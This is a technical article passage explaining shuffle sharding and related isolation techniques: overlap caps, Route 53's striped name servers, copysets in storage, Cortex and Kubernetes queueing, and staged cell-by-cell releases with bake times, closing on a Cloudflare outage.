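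Because the program stores nothing, it can't compare one customer's shard with another's, and some shards will overlap heavily by chance. If 100 customers each get four of 20 workers, there are 4,845 possible shards but 4,950 pairs of customers, so on average about one pair will have identical shards and another 65 will share three workers.

Changing the list of workers causes a second problem. If the operator adds a worker, a plain shuffle of the longer list may give most customers a completely new shard. This is usually tolerable when the workers store no data, although a customer sending poison requests during the change could crash both its old and new workers. A common remedy is to hash the customer's number with each worker's name and pick the k workers with the highest results. A twenty-first worker enters a customer's shard only if it ranks among that customer's top four, which happens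 for about 19% of customers. Each of them exchanges one worker.

Golden also covers customers who need more than k workers. The load balancer can add a constant to the seed, generate a second shard that doesn't overlap the first, and combine the two. Or it can take twelve workers from the shuffled list instead of six. Either way, a poison request from that customer can crash twice as many workers.

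### Assigning shards by search

Infima's other algorithm keeps a record of every shard it has assigned. It draws a new shard at random and checks it against all the earlier ones. If the new shard shares too many workers with any of them, the algorithm draws again. In AWS's example, each customer gets four of 20 workers, and no two customers can share more than two workers.

Written out in pseudocode, with a faster check than comparing the shard with every earlier one, the search looks like this:

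```
cap  = 2              # most workers that two customers may share
used = empty set      # groups of (cap + 1) workers already taken

function assign(customer):
    repeat up to max_tries times:
        shard = empty set
        for each zone:
            pick the required number of workers at random from this zone
            add them to shard
        groups = all groups of (cap + 1) workers in shard
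        if none of these groups is in used:
            add all of them to used
            save shard as this customer's shard
            return shard
    stop and alert the operator: no shard found
```

Two shards break a cap of two shared workers if they have three or more in common, so the program stores every group of three workers that an existing shard contains. A shard of four workers contains four such groups, so checking a new shard takes four lookups, however many customers the service has.

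The program runs in the control plane, and only when a customer signs up. Existing customers keep their shards if it stops. Two copies must not assign shards at the same time, because each could approve a shard that conflicts with the other's.

A cap on overlap greatly reduces the number of customers that a pool can hold. Twenty workers form 1,140 different groups of three. Each four-worker shard contains four of these groups, and no two shards can share one, so at most 285 of the 4,845 possible shards can exist together. A random search will usually find fewer, because the remaining groups don't fit together into new shards. It can always place at least 75 customers, though, since each shard rules out only itself and the 64 others that share exactly three workers with it. An operator who expects 1,000 customers and wants to keep the cap needs at least 30 workers, and probably many more.

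Golden's load balancer can also enforce a cap on overlap. It replaces the overlapping workers with others further down the shuffled list instead of drawing the whole shard again. In the patent's example, two shards of six workers each may share five, so the cap rules out only identical shards.

### Spreading each shard over zones

A shard drawn at random may have all its workers in one availability zone. Suppose eight workers are divided equally between two zones. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 have both workers in the same zone, six in each zone. If one zone loses power, the 21% of customers with both workers there lose service.

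Infima avoids this by drawing a fixed number of workers from each zone, as the inner loop of the pseudocode does. With one worker from each zone, every customer still has a worker when either zone fails. However, only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs remain, so a poison request now cuts off 6.3% of customers instead of 3.6%. This is worthwhile for most operators, because a zone failure would otherwise affect far more customers.

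The case for splitting shards across zones is weaker for shards of four in such a small pool. Only one of the 70 possible shards lies entirely in a given zone, so with random assignment, 1.4% of customers would lose all their workers if that zone failed. Taking two workers from each zone removes that risk but leaves 36 possible shards, which raises the impact of a poison request from 1.4% to 2.8% of customers.

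Choosing the same number of servers in each zone also helps balance load. Cortex, a database for monitoring data, does this with an assignment algorithm inspired by Infima's. According to its design document, *Shuffle sharding and zone awareness*, the servers in a zone with fewer copies would each have to carry more load.

### Why Amazon built Route 53 this way

AWS developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, the DNS service it announced in December 2010 (All Things Distributed, *Expanding the Cloud with DNS*, 2010). When someone visits a website, a program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider, requests the site's address from one of the domain's name servers. If all of a domain's name servers stop responding, new visitors can't find the site, even if the site itself is working.

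AWS says it didn't originally plan to host customers' domains, but customers wanted to use its storage and load balancers for bare names like "amazon.com" as well as for "www.amazon.com". DNS can hand over part of a domain to another provider, but a design decision from the 1980s prevents this for the bare name. The addresses of AWS's services also changed constantly, so customers couldn't copy them into their settings, and AWS had to host the whole domain.

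Hosting domains meant defending them against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines at once. DNS is an easy target because it mostly uses a protocol that lets senders forge their return address. According to AWS, adding servers was a losing strategy because each one cost thousands of dollars, while attackers could add hijacked machines for pennies. Buying enough specialised filtering equipment to cover every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the launch by months.

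The engineers therefore wanted to spend money only on the domains under attack. To do that, they had to prevent an attack on one domain from disabling the others in the meantime.

DNS suited shuffle sharding well because a domain normally lists several name servers and resolvers already try another if one doesn't answer, so AWS didn't have to persuade its customers, or their visitors, to write retry logic. *DNS nameservers* (2024), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, tested what resolvers do when no name server answers. BIND, a widely used resolver program, tried all four of a domain's name servers and gave up after 10 seconds. Unbound, another resolver program, sent 52 queries over more than five minutes. APNIC sees little point in trying for that long because the device that made the request usually stops waiting after about 10 seconds.

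### Four name servers from four stripes

Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four of them to each domain. The servers are called virtual because they don't correspond to particular machines, so AWS can move them between machines to manage capacity. There are 730,862,190,080 ways to choose four servers from 2,048, a number AWS cites as 730 billion. AWS also guarantees that no two customer domains share more than two virtual name servers.

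That guarantee limits the number of domains, because no two can share the same three name servers. There are C(2048,3) = 1,429,559,296 groups of three, and each domain's four servers contain four of them. The limit is therefore 1,429,559,296 / 4 = 357,389,824 domains, about one for every 2,045 possible combinations of four servers.

An ideal assignment could reach this limit exactly. One way is to number the name servers from 0 to 2,047 in binary and allow only sets of four whose numbers have, between them, an even number of 1s in each digit position. Any three members then determine the fourth, so two different sets can never share three.

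Route 53 doesn't choose from all 730 billion combinations. *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation*, by the AWS engineer Lee-Ming Zen, explains one of the trade-offs in its design, and the website Bizety quotes the details. AWS divides the name servers into four groups, called stripes, according to the top-level domain in their names, and gives each customer domain one name server from each stripe. A new domain can share at most two name servers with any domain created earlier.

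Publicly listed name servers fit this description. An AWS support article shows two sets of four, and each set has one name ending in .com, one in .net, one in .org and one in .co.uk. The numbers in the names are also consistent with four stripes of 512. Both .com servers have numbers below 512, both .net servers have numbers between 512 and 1,023, and the .org and .co.uk servers continue the pattern.

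With one name server from each stripe, the number of combinations falls to 512^4 = 68,719,476,736, or 9.4% of the published figure. The maximum number of domains under the cap also falls, to 512^3 = 134,217,728, because each domain needs a different choice of servers in the first three stripes. Two domains with the same choice would share three servers, which is more than the cap allows. One way to reach this limit is to number the servers in each stripe from 0 to 511, add the numbers of the first three chosen, and use the remainder after division by 512 to pick the fourth.

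| | Any four of 2,048 | One from each stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 730,862,190,080 | 68,719,476,736 |
| Most domains under a cap of two | 357,389,824 | 134,217,728 |
| Chance that two random domains share one server | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| Two servers | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| Three servers | 1 in 89 million | 1 in 34 million |
| All four | 1 in 731 billion | 1 in 69 billion |

The lower limit still leaves a lot of room. APNIC's *DNS nameservers* (2025) found that 109,766 of the million most popular domains had name servers in Amazon's network, most of them presumably on Route 53. The limit is more than 1,200 times that count, although the total number of domains on Route 53 must be larger. If AWS assigned those 109,766 domains at random without checking for overlap, about 180 pairs would share three or more name servers. A random search that rejects such overlaps can always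 place at least 33.6 million domains.

The stripes also determine where AWS answers queries. Route 53 uses anycast, in which many locations announce the same internet address and the network delivers each query to a nearby one. AWS had more than 50 such locations when Zen's article appeared, and AWS's *Appendix B* now gives over 200. AWS announces only some of the stripes from each location. Announcing all four from every location would be fastest, but if the nearest location failed while still announcing them, a resolver could try all four of a domain's name servers and reach the same broken location each time. In the example that Bizety quotes, Sydney might serve .com and .net, so a resolver in Australia has to go further for the other two, but it can still reach them if Sydney fails.

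This makes some queries slower. AWS expected the effect to be small because about 80% of resolvers favour the name server that answers fastest. But in a later APNIC test with four name servers on three continents, only 199 of about 500 resolvers with a strong preference favoured the nearest one. The slowdown may therefore be larger than AWS expected, although the protection against a failed location doesn't depend on resolvers choosing the fastest server.

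### When a flood hits one domain

Suppose an attacker floods one domain on Route 53 while a million others are using it, and the traffic overloads all four of the domain's virtual name servers. About 7,800 other domains lose one of their name servers, and about 23 lose two. Because of the cap, no other domain loses more than two. If AWS had divided the 2,048 name servers into 512 fixed groups of four, about 1,950 other domains would have lost all four.

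AWS claims that such an attack will not noticeably affect any other customer's domain. This is nearly right, but a resolver may still try an overloaded name server first and wait for an answer that doesn't come. In APNIC's test with four servers that didn't answer, BIND sent seven queries in 10 seconds, or one every 1.4 seconds on average. A visitor to one of the 23 domains could therefore wait a few seconds for an address if the resolver tried both overloaded servers first. Resolvers like BIND track how quickly each name server answers, so later lookups should mostly avoid the slow ones.

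The cap also helps engineers identify which domain is under attack. No two domains share more than two name servers, so three overloaded servers are enough to identify the target, even if the attack traffic contains no readable query. AWS's engineers can then move that domain to capacity reserved for domains under attack. Only that domain then needs the expensive defences, which was the original aim. AWS has since added its own traffic filters, which *Amazon Shield mitigation logic for CloudFront and Route 53* describes as inspecting traffic continually.

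The arithmetic treats each virtual name server as an independent worker, which is only partly true. Several virtual servers may run on the same machine, and all those at one location share its internet connection. A flood of traffic large enough to fill that connection affects every domain the location serves, regardless of their shards. The stripes give resolvers other locations to try, but a flood from all over the world can reach many locations at once. Route 53 also needs filters and spare capacity to handle an attack of that size.

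Customers can give up part of the protection by sharing name servers among their own domains. AWS's *Configuring white-label name servers* explains how to use one set of four name servers for several domains, under the customer's own names. This is convenient for a company with many domains, but an attack on any one of them then reaches the name servers they all share.

Akamai, which also runs a large DNS service, uses a similar design with far fewer units. *Finding the Best Servers to Answer Queries* (Preston, 2021) describes 24 anycast addresses, which Akamai calls clouds, each served from many locations. Every customer gets a unique combination of six clouds, and Akamai, like AWS, limits how many clouds each location announces. There are 134,596 ways to choose six of 24, but the combinations overlap much more than Route 53's. Two random customers have an 86% chance of sharing at least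 one cloud, and if no two customers could share more than two, Akamai could serve at most 101 customers. Akamai relies more on spare capacity, and Preston reports that normal traffic typically uses less than 1% of what its name servers can handle.

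## Running shuffle sharding in servers, queues and databases

Route 53's customers didn't have to change anything because resolvers already tried another name server when one didn't answer. Most services lack this built-in retry. To get the same isolation for web servers, queues or databases, an operator must have customers' programs retry within their shard, keep those retries out of the rest of the pool, and leave the surviving workers enough spare capacity. Omitting any of these can undo the isolation.

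### Retries that stay within the shard

In the earlier example of 100 workers with five per customer, one customer's poison request crashes all five of that customer's workers. Almost no other customer loses all five, but 23% lose at least one. If each customer's program picks one of its five workers at random for every request, 5% of first attempts reach a crashed worker. With one retry at a different worker, 0.2% of requests still fail, and a second retry lowers that to 0.006%. Without retries, 23% of customers see errors, compared with 5% if the workers were divided into twenty fixed shards of five.

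The retry has to go to a different worker. If a program picks again from all five, a customer with one crashed worker will see 4% of requests fail twice in a row, when none need to. A program that has saved the crashed worker's address may go back to it every time. A frozen worker doesn't refuse the connection, so the program also needs a time limit, and if that limit is 30 seconds, the person waiting has probably left. AWS expects other customers to notice little or nothing, but only if engineers have carefully implemented and tested the retries for this kind of partial failure.

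Retries also have to stay within the shard, because falling back to the other 95 workers would let the poison request crash those too.

A system can have such a fallback without anyone intending it. Cortex and Loki, Grafana Labs' log database, both run customers' queries on a pool of programs called queriers, and the operator can restrict each customer to a few of them. Grafana Labs' *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding* explains that when a query crashes a querier, Loki immediately adds a healthy one to the customer's shard. If the customer repeats the query, the replacement crashes too, and so on through the pool. Cortex has the same problem, which its documentation calls the "query of death". Both systems have a setting that delays the replacement, and the suggested delay is one minute.

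That one-minute delay helps only if crashed queriers restart within it. Suppose there are 50 queriers and each customer gets four. A querier that restarts in time returns to its old place, and the harmful query never reaches the other 46. If crashed queriers stay down much longer, the customer gets up to four new ones every minute and could crash all 50 in about 12 minutes. Any system that automatically replaces failed workers needs a similar delay.

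### When several customers cause trouble at once

The chance of losing a whole shard rises quickly from one in 75 million as more customers misbehave at the same time. The table compares shuffle sharding with twenty fixed shards of five workers.

| Workers down | Cut off with shuffle sharding | Lose at least one worker with shuffle sharding | Cut off with fixed shards | Extra load on survivors with shuffle sharding |
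|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 75,287,520 | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.07% | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 97% | 50% | 94% |

The figures for fixed shards assume that each harmful customer crashes exactly one shard. With shuffle sharding, bringing down 50 workers takes at least ten harmful customers, and usually more because their shards overlap. Ten customers chosen at random would crash about 40 workers.

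If half the workers fail, shuffle sharding cuts off only 2.8% of customers, provided the other half can handle almost twice their normal load. If the workers were using more than about 51% of their capacity before the failure, the remaining workers become overloaded and may crash too, cutting off everyone. Fixed shards would cut off 50% of customers, but the workers serving the other customers would take on no extra load. With shuffle sharding and 25 workers down, the threshold is about 75% of capacity, so an operator who runs workers at 70% can rely on the figures in the table's first two rows but not the third.

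AWS says that shuffle sharding usually adds no cost, which is reasonable for normal operation but leaves out this reserve. Shuffle sharding may also be slightly less efficient. In a simulation published by DZone, a website for programmers, a service that spread requests over all its workers handled about 5% more queries than a shuffle-sharded one before it began to degrade. When the simulation added queries that used all of a processor and never finished, shuffle sharding did about 25% better.

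### Why shuffling doesn't help when machines fail at random

Customers cause the faults in the table. Disks wear out and power supplies break regardless of how customers are assigned to shards, and shuffle sharding is no better on average than fixed shards for such failures.

Suppose 25 of the 100 machines fail at random. A customer loses service if all five of its workers are among them, which has a probability of C(25,5) / C(100,5), or 0.07%. This probability doesn't depend on which workers other customers use, so it is the same for fixed shards. In the table, 25% of customers on fixed shards lose service only because poison requests take down whole shards at a time.

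The two designs group losses differently. With twenty fixed shards, there is a 1.4% chance that the failures disable a whole shard, in which case at least 5% of customers lose service together. With shuffle sharding and 10,000 customers, about seven lose service on average, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one does. If only ten machines fail, the chance that anyone loses service is about 1 in 15,000 with fixed shards and 1 in 30 with shuffle sharding.

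A brief web service outage is usually easier to handle if it affects seven customers rather than 500. Choosing between harm to a few customers and harm to many is harder with stored data, which may be lost permanently.

### Copysets: rare large losses or frequent small ones

*Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) studies this choice in storage systems that keep three copies of each chunk of data on different machines. Placing the copies at random protects well against single failures. But once or twice a year a data centre loses power, and typically 0.5% to 1% of the machines don't restart afterwards. In a large system with millions of chunks, those machines will probably include all three that held copies of some chunk.

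A copyset is a set of machines that holds all the copies of some chunk of data. Data is lost whenever a whole copyset fails, so a system with more copysets is more likely to lose data. A shuffle shard is much the same, since it is a set of workers that cuts off a customer if all of them fail together.

"Copysets: Reducing the Frequency of Data Loss in Cloud Storage" gives an example with nine machines and three copies of each chunk of data. A copyset is a set of three machines that holds all the copies of a chunk. If the first copy goes on a random machine and the other two go on any two of the next four machines, 54 of the 84 possible sets of three are copysets, so the chance of losing data when three machines fail at once is 64%. If the machines are instead arranged in a three-by-three grid and only the rows and columns are used as copysets, each machine shares data with four others. There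 are then only six copysets, and the chance of loss falls to 7%.

The difference is much larger in large clusters. Cidon and colleagues calculated the chance that a 5,000-machine cluster running RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps data in memory, would lose data if 1% of its machines failed to restart after a power cut. The chance was 99.99% with random placement and 0.15% with each machine in a single copyset. With one power cut a year, the cluster would lose data almost every year with random placement, but only about once in 625 years with single copysets.

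Storing copies on fixed groups of machines doesn't reduce the average amount of data lost, because each chunk is still as likely to lose all three copies. Adaltas' *Hadoop Ozone part 3* (2019) shows this with 300 machines, three of which fail. If the data is spread over all 4,455,100 possible groups of three, the system is certain to lose one part in 4,455,100 of it. If the data is confined to 100 fixed groups, the system has a 1 in 44,551 chance of losing 1% of it, which is the same loss on average.

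The losses Cidon and colleagues report don't fit this equality. They give 64 gigabytes every 625 years with copysets and 344 megabytes a year with random placement, or 215 gigabytes over 625 years. The second total is a little over three times the first, so one figure may include all three copies of the data and the other only one.

Having very few copysets, however, slows recovery. If a machine shares its data with only two others, those two have to supply everything needed to rebuild it, which may overload them. Cidon and colleagues therefore shuffle the list of machines, cut it into groups of three, and repeat with a new shuffle. Each round gives every machine two more partners. A configuration like Facebook's, with 5,000 machines and ten partners each, needs five rounds and about 8,300 copysets, compared with about 275,000 under random placement. This reduces the chance of losing data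 in a power cut from 22.8% to 0.78%.

The same compromise would work for shuffle sharding. Dividing 100 workers into groups of five ten times gives 200 shards, each with 0.5% of the customers. A poison request then cuts off 0.5% of customers, which is far more than with random shards but a tenth of the share with fixed ones. If 25 workers fail at random, the chance that any customer loses service is at most 14%.

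Cidon and colleagues report that several storage operators wanted fewer losses, even if each one was larger. Kannan Muthukkaruppan of Facebook explained that finding and recovering lost data takes a lot of work even when only one block is missing. Robert Chansler of LinkedIn thought fewer, larger losses would reduce total downtime. LinkedIn's policy was never to turn off its storage clusters, because restarting them put data at risk. Luiz André Barroso of Google expected services that can't work with even a little data missing to choose rare, large losses, but thought some providers might prefer frequent small ones, which are less likely to cause sudden surges of repair traffic.

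An operator should use few combinations if the cost of an incident is mostly the same however many customers it affects, as it was for Facebook. Many combinations are better if the cost rises with the number of customers affected and customers cause most of the faults, which is probably true of most services whose workers store nothing.

### Databases that need two copies out of three

Shuffle sharding becomes more complicated when a customer can lose service before all its workers have failed. Cortex stores each series of measurements, such as one server's temperature over time, on three machines called ingesters, and a write succeeds only if two of the three confirm it. By default, Cortex spreads each customer's series over all the ingesters. If any two ingesters fail, nearly every customer may have some series with copies on both, and writes can fail for everyone.

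With shuffle sharding, two ingester failures can affect only customers who have both ingesters in their shard. Grafana Labs' *How shuffle sharding in Cortex leads to better scalability and more isolation* (2021) puts the share of such customers at less than 2.5% when each customer has four of 52 ingesters. The exact share is (4 × 3) / (52 × 51), or 0.45%.

Larger shards are riskier in Cortex, although in a service that needs only one working server per customer, adding servers to a shard makes a total outage less likely. If two of 52 Cortex ingesters fail, a customer with 20 ingesters has a 14% chance of having both in its shard. But large customers need many ingesters to carry their load, so Grafana Labs sizes each shard in proportion to the customer's number of series.

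Grafana Labs engineers simulated about 60 to 70 ingesters and 1,000 customers with an average of 100,000 series each. When each customer was assigned one ingester for every 20,000 series, the load varied by roughly 20% between ingesters, and an outage of two ingesters affected about 2% of customers. At 40,000 series per ingester, the same outage affected fewer than 1% of customers, but the busiest ingester held twice as many series as the least busy. Grafana Labs chose 20,000 to 30,000 for its own clusters and reports that its larger ones behaved as the simulation predicted.

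Stored data also makes shards harder to change. When Cortex adds an ingester to a customer's shard, recent measurements are still on the old ingesters, so queries have to read from every ingester that may have received the customer's data within a set period. With the default settings, that period must be longer than about three hours. Reducing a shard is harder, because Cortex doesn't record the shard's previous size and may miss data. The operator has to turn off shuffle sharding for reads, reduce the shard, wait for the period to pass and then turn shuffle sharding for reads back on.

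### Choosing the shorter queue

When the workers are queues, customers' programs don't need to retry. The service can check the length of each queue in the customer's shard and put the request in the shortest.

AWS uses shuffle sharding in Lambda, which runs code on demand for more than 1.5 million customers a month. In Lambda's asynchronous mode, a customer submits a job without waiting for the result, and Lambda stores the job in a queue until it can run it. In *Handling billions of invocations*, Aleksandrov and Pandey describe how such a system can develop. With one shared queue, a customer who submits a million jobs delays everyone. If the system adds queues and assigns each job to one at random, that customer's jobs spread to all of them. Hashing each customer to one queue confines the delay to that queue, but the other customers who share it cannot avoid the delay.

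Lambda therefore assigns several queues to each customer and puts each job in the one with the smallest backlog. In Aleksandrov and Pandey's example, 100 queues with two per customer give 4,950 possible pairs, so 0.02% of customers share both queues with a given heavy user. With three queues per customer, 0.0006% share all three. Aleksandrov and Pandey call the technique "remarkably effective" but publish no measurements from Lambda. The system can also move a customer to its own queue when that customer's traffic surges.

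Choosing the shorter of two queues greatly reduces queue lengths even without shards. Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026), in *Balanced allocation*, simulated 1,000 queues running at 95% of capacity. When each job went to a random queue, the average queue held 18.75 jobs and the longest about 136. Sending each job to the shorter of two random queues cut the average to 3.24 and the longest to about seven.

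If the load is λ, the share of queues with at least i jobs is λ^i when each job joins a random queue, and λ^(2^i − 1) when it joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues. At 95% load, 70% of queues have at least seven jobs under the first method, compared with 0.15% under the second.

Diwan and colleagues also simulated bursts in which 20% more jobs arrived. After four bursts, the average queue under random placement was 70% longer than it would have been without them, while queues had almost completely recovered when each job had two to four to choose from. Out-of-date information reduces this benefit, and considering more queues can then do harm, because many jobs may join the same queue before the information shows that it has filled up. These results don't fully apply to shuffle sharding, because the simulation drew new queues for every job, whereas a shuffle-sharded customer keeps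 the same few.

### Kubernetes: queues inside one server

Shuffle sharding can also protect parts of a single program. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, handles requests to view or change the system through a program called the API server. *KEP-1040* (2019), the design document for the server's queueing method, describes a bug that made one component send requests in a tight loop. The designers wanted to stop such bugs from taking down the whole system.

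The API server limits how many requests it works on at once and queues the rest. It sorts requests into priority levels and then into flows, usually one per user or per project. It hashes each flow's name to pick a fixed set of queues, called a hand, and puts each of the flow's requests in whichever queue in the hand has the least work waiting. The server then takes requests from the queues, giving each queue a fair turn. With 128 queues and a hand of six, there are about 5.4 billion possible hands.

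A larger hand protects better against one heavy user but worse against several. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* gives the probability that heavy users occupy every queue in a light user's hand:

| Queues | Hand size | One heavy user | Four heavy users | Sixteen heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 1 in 65 million | 6.3% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 12 | 1 in 226 million | 11.4% | 99.4% |
| 64 | 8 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 0.05% | 36% |
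| 128 | 8 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 0.0003% | 2.7% |

Doubling the number of queues from 64 to 128 reduces the risk from sixteen heavy users from 36% to 2.7%. The extra queues need only some memory, so shuffle sharding takes far fewer resources with queues than with servers. A larger hand also lets one user have more requests waiting. A sample listing in *API Priority and Fairness*, part of the documentation for the NearNodeFlash storage project, shows 128 queues, a hand of six and a limit of 50 requests per queue, so a single flow can have up to 300 requests waiting.

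The protection depends on how the operator groups requests into flows. Kubernetes warns that if the operator separates flows by user but the bad behaviour comes from one project with many users, the requests will spread over all the queues. The queues also all run inside the API server, so they can limit the harm from a flood of requests, but a request that crashes the server stops every queue.

### Changing the shards regularly

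With fixed assignments, a customer may share queues with a heavy user indefinitely. In February 2026, Brooker's *SFQ* proposed combining shuffle sharding with stochastic fairness queueing, a 1990 method for sharing a network connection. That method hashes each customer to one of a fixed number of queues and serves the queues in turn. It changes the hash from time to time, so two customers who share a queue soon separate. Brooker instead gives each customer two queues, puts each request in the shorter one and periodically picks new pairs.

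Jaffray (2026), in *Simulating Queueing*, simulated the method one step at a time, with one noisy client and several ordinary ones:

- When requests went to all the queues in turn, the noisy client took up most of the processing time.
- With one hashed queue per client, most ordinary clients did better, but one that apparently shared the noisy client's queue got almost nothing done.
- Giving each client two queues helped further, though some clients still had better luck than others.
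- Changing the pairs regularly evened out the remaining differences and reduced the noisy client's effect.

Jaffray's small simulation supports Brooker's reasoning but doesn't show how large the gain would be in a real service. Brooker also assumes that only a small proportion of customers are noisy.

Changing the pairs works for floods but not for poison requests. If one customer's requests keep crashing its servers, every change gives that customer healthy servers to crash, much as the automatic replacement does in Loki and Cortex. Changing the pairs is also impractical for databases, since each change would mean moving the customer's data.

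### Shuffle sharding inside a cell

AWS allows shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells, because a cell must be self-contained and share no state. It also warns that shuffle sharding is "a bit trickier" for components that store data.

Suppose a service has 1,000 workers in ten cells of 100, and each customer gets five workers. If all five are in the customer's own cell, a poison request takes at least one worker from 23% of the customers in that cell, or 2.3% of all customers. If the operator instead picks each customer's five from all 1,000 workers, the request takes at least one worker from 2.5% of all customers. Almost no other customer loses all five workers in either case, so shuffling across cells offers no real advantage against poison requests.

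If a bad software version installed in one cell simply crashes and retries work, shuffling across cells would cut off fewer customers than shuffling inside them. With shards inside cells, all the customers in that cell depend on the new version, so 10% of customers lose service. With shards across cells, 41% of customers have at least one worker in the bad cell, but only about 1 in 110,000 has all five there.

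The argument for AWS's rule is that some faults don't cause a clean crash. If the new version of the invoicing service calculates tax incorrectly, customers' programs still get an answer, so they don't retry, and 41% of customers may receive wrong invoices instead of 10%. Workers in different cells would also need access to the same customer's records, so the cells would have to share a database or copy data to one another. A corrupted record could then spread between cells.

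Shuffle sharding within a cell can limit how much customers there harm one another, without weakening the isolation between cells. MaisonBisson's *Shuffle sharding in Dropbox's storage infrastructure* describes how Dropbox, a file-storage company, divides its storage into cells of about 50 petabytes and spreads volumes of data partly at random over the machines in each. Every machine holds several thousand volumes. By Cidon and colleagues' reasoning, this creates many copysets and so makes it more likely that some data is lost when several machines fail together. However, each volume stays within a single cell.

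The patent *Cell-based storage system with failure isolation* describes a similar design for a database. It stores each section of data on a shuffled set of machines, a majority of which must agree. As in Physalia, a section that shares only one machine with an overloaded neighbour can still reach a majority.

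## Releasing changes one cell at a time

A poison request harms only one cell because the router sends it to only one. But the operator intends to install a new software version in every cell. If all the cells get a version with a serious bug at the same time, every customer loses service, just as they would without cells. Cells limit the harm only if the operator updates them at different times and stops when the first ones fail.

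### Waves and bake time

Engineers call the wait after each step the bake time. A release to a cell-based service goes roughly like this:

1. Put the cells in order, starting with those where a failure would do the least harm.
2. Group them into waves, each larger than the one before.
3. Install the new version in the first wave.
4. Wait for the bake time, comparing the updated cells with those still running the old version.
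5. If the updated cells are healthy, continue with the next wave. If they aren't, stop and automatically put the old version back, which engineers call a rollback.

The waves grow because each healthy wave makes it less likely that the release contains a serious bug, so the operator can take a larger risk to finish sooner. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, says in IPS News' *At Amazon, it's a 'hands-off' approach to continuous integration and continuous deployment* that this balances risk and speed well.

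Suppose the invoicing service has grown to 50 equal cells, and the operator updates them in waves of 1, 3, 10 and 36, one hour apart. A fault that shows within 20 minutes harms only the first cell, or 2% of customers. One that takes two and a half hours to show reaches 14 cells, or 28% of customers. The last wave starts after three hours, so a fault that takes longer than that to show reaches every customer.

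The bake time must therefore be longer than the time a fault takes to appear plus the time needed to notice it and stop the release. If a fault appears after 50 minutes and monitoring takes another 15 to confirm it, an hour is too short.

AWS puts most of the waiting at the start of a release. It typically waits at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions and two to four hours after each later wave, according to Liguori's figures, which Graphite quotes. The table uses similar waits for the 50 cells.

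| Time until the fault shows | Cells reached with one-hour waits | Cells reached with waits of 12, 2 and 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 90 minutes | 4 (8%) | 1 (2%) |
| 2.5 hours | 14 (28%) | 1 (2%) |
| 5 hours | 50 (100%) | 1 (2%) |
| 13 hours | 50 (100%) | 4 (8%) |

The second schedule takes 16 hours to reach the last wave instead of three, and that delay has its own cost.

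A fault that has reached 14 cells may not have harmed them all. If the new version leaks memory and crashes a cell after two and a half hours, only the first cell has crashed, and a quick rollback can save the other 13. If the new version has been writing wrong totals into invoices from the first minute, all 14 cells have bad records, and rolling back won't correct them. Brooker warns that rollback, one of the most powerful tools for managing risk, doesn't work for some mistakes in systems that store data.

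Sometimes the old version can't run once the new one has run. Liguori's article, which AWS (2021) reproduced in comments to a US standards agency, describes a test for this. Before a release reaches any customer, AWS installs it on one machine in a test environment where everything else still runs the old version. The test can reveal, for example, that the new version writes data in a format the old one can't read.

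Hours are also an imperfect measure of baking, because most bugs appear when the system is doing work. A version that runs overnight in a cell nobody is using has hardly been tested. AWS therefore also requires a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to a particular operation. A hundred requests are enough to catch a version that fails constantly, but a bug that affects one request in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being missed. After 3,000 requests, that chance falls to 5%.

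No practical bake time catches everything. A bug in the invoicing service's month-end statements won't show up in any test that finishes by the 20th, and the bug that took down Fastly had been in place for nearly four weeks before the outage.

AWS says it also has a rule against releasing changes to several availability zones in a region at the same time. If each cell is in a single zone, an operator who follows this rule has to update the 36 cells in the last wave one zone at a time.

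### Comparing updated cells with the others

A small first wave is useful only if the operator can see what happens in it. If one cell in 50 starts failing 4% of its requests, the error rate for the whole service rises by just 0.08 percentage points, which is easy to miss. AWS therefore recommends monitoring each cell separately and having a way to trace each request to the cell that handled it.

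Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, automates the check. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues describe the company's system, Health Mediated Deployments. In their example, it measures the share of requests that returned a server error over the last ten minutes, with a limit of 0.1%. If results get worse where the new code is running, the system restores the old version without waiting for an engineer.

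Errors can exceed a fixed limit for reasons unrelated to a release. If an internet provider has trouble, for example, errors may rise in all 50 cells. Comparing updated cells with untouched ones over the same minutes rules out most such causes. But if the new version damages something that all the cells share, the untouched cells get worse too and the comparison misses the problem, so an operator needs both the comparison and the fixed limit.

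Small differences in failure rate take many requests to detect. Suppose the old version fails 0.1% of requests and the new one fails 0.2%. After 1,000 requests, the operator would expect two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. After 10,000, the operator would expect about 20 instead of 10, which is hard to explain by chance.

Watching more measurements catches more kinds of fault but also causes more false alarms. If an operator checks 20 measurements after every wave, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will stop 18% of waves and more than half of four-wave releases. That is tolerable if a false alarm delays a release by only a few hours. Cloudflare lets each team decide how sensitive its checks should be.

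Brahmbhatt and colleagues measure how quickly the checks react by running them on recorded data from past incidents. An operator can use the same method to set the bake time, because it shows how long a real fault went unnoticed, though it can't predict how long a new kind of fault will take to detect.

### Two global outages at Cloudflare

By late 2025, Cloudflare was already releasing software this way, first to its own employees, then to free users and then to growing shares of other customers. But it didn't release configuration changes this way, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Its Quicksilver system delivered them to 90% of its servers within seconds.

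The first outage, on 18 November 2025, began with a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. A database query produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began returning duplicate rows. These pushed the file from its usual 60 or so entries past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that errors first affected customers' traffic at 11:28 UTC. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors the internet from outside, saw a significant percentage of the services that depend on Cloudflare fail within minutes.

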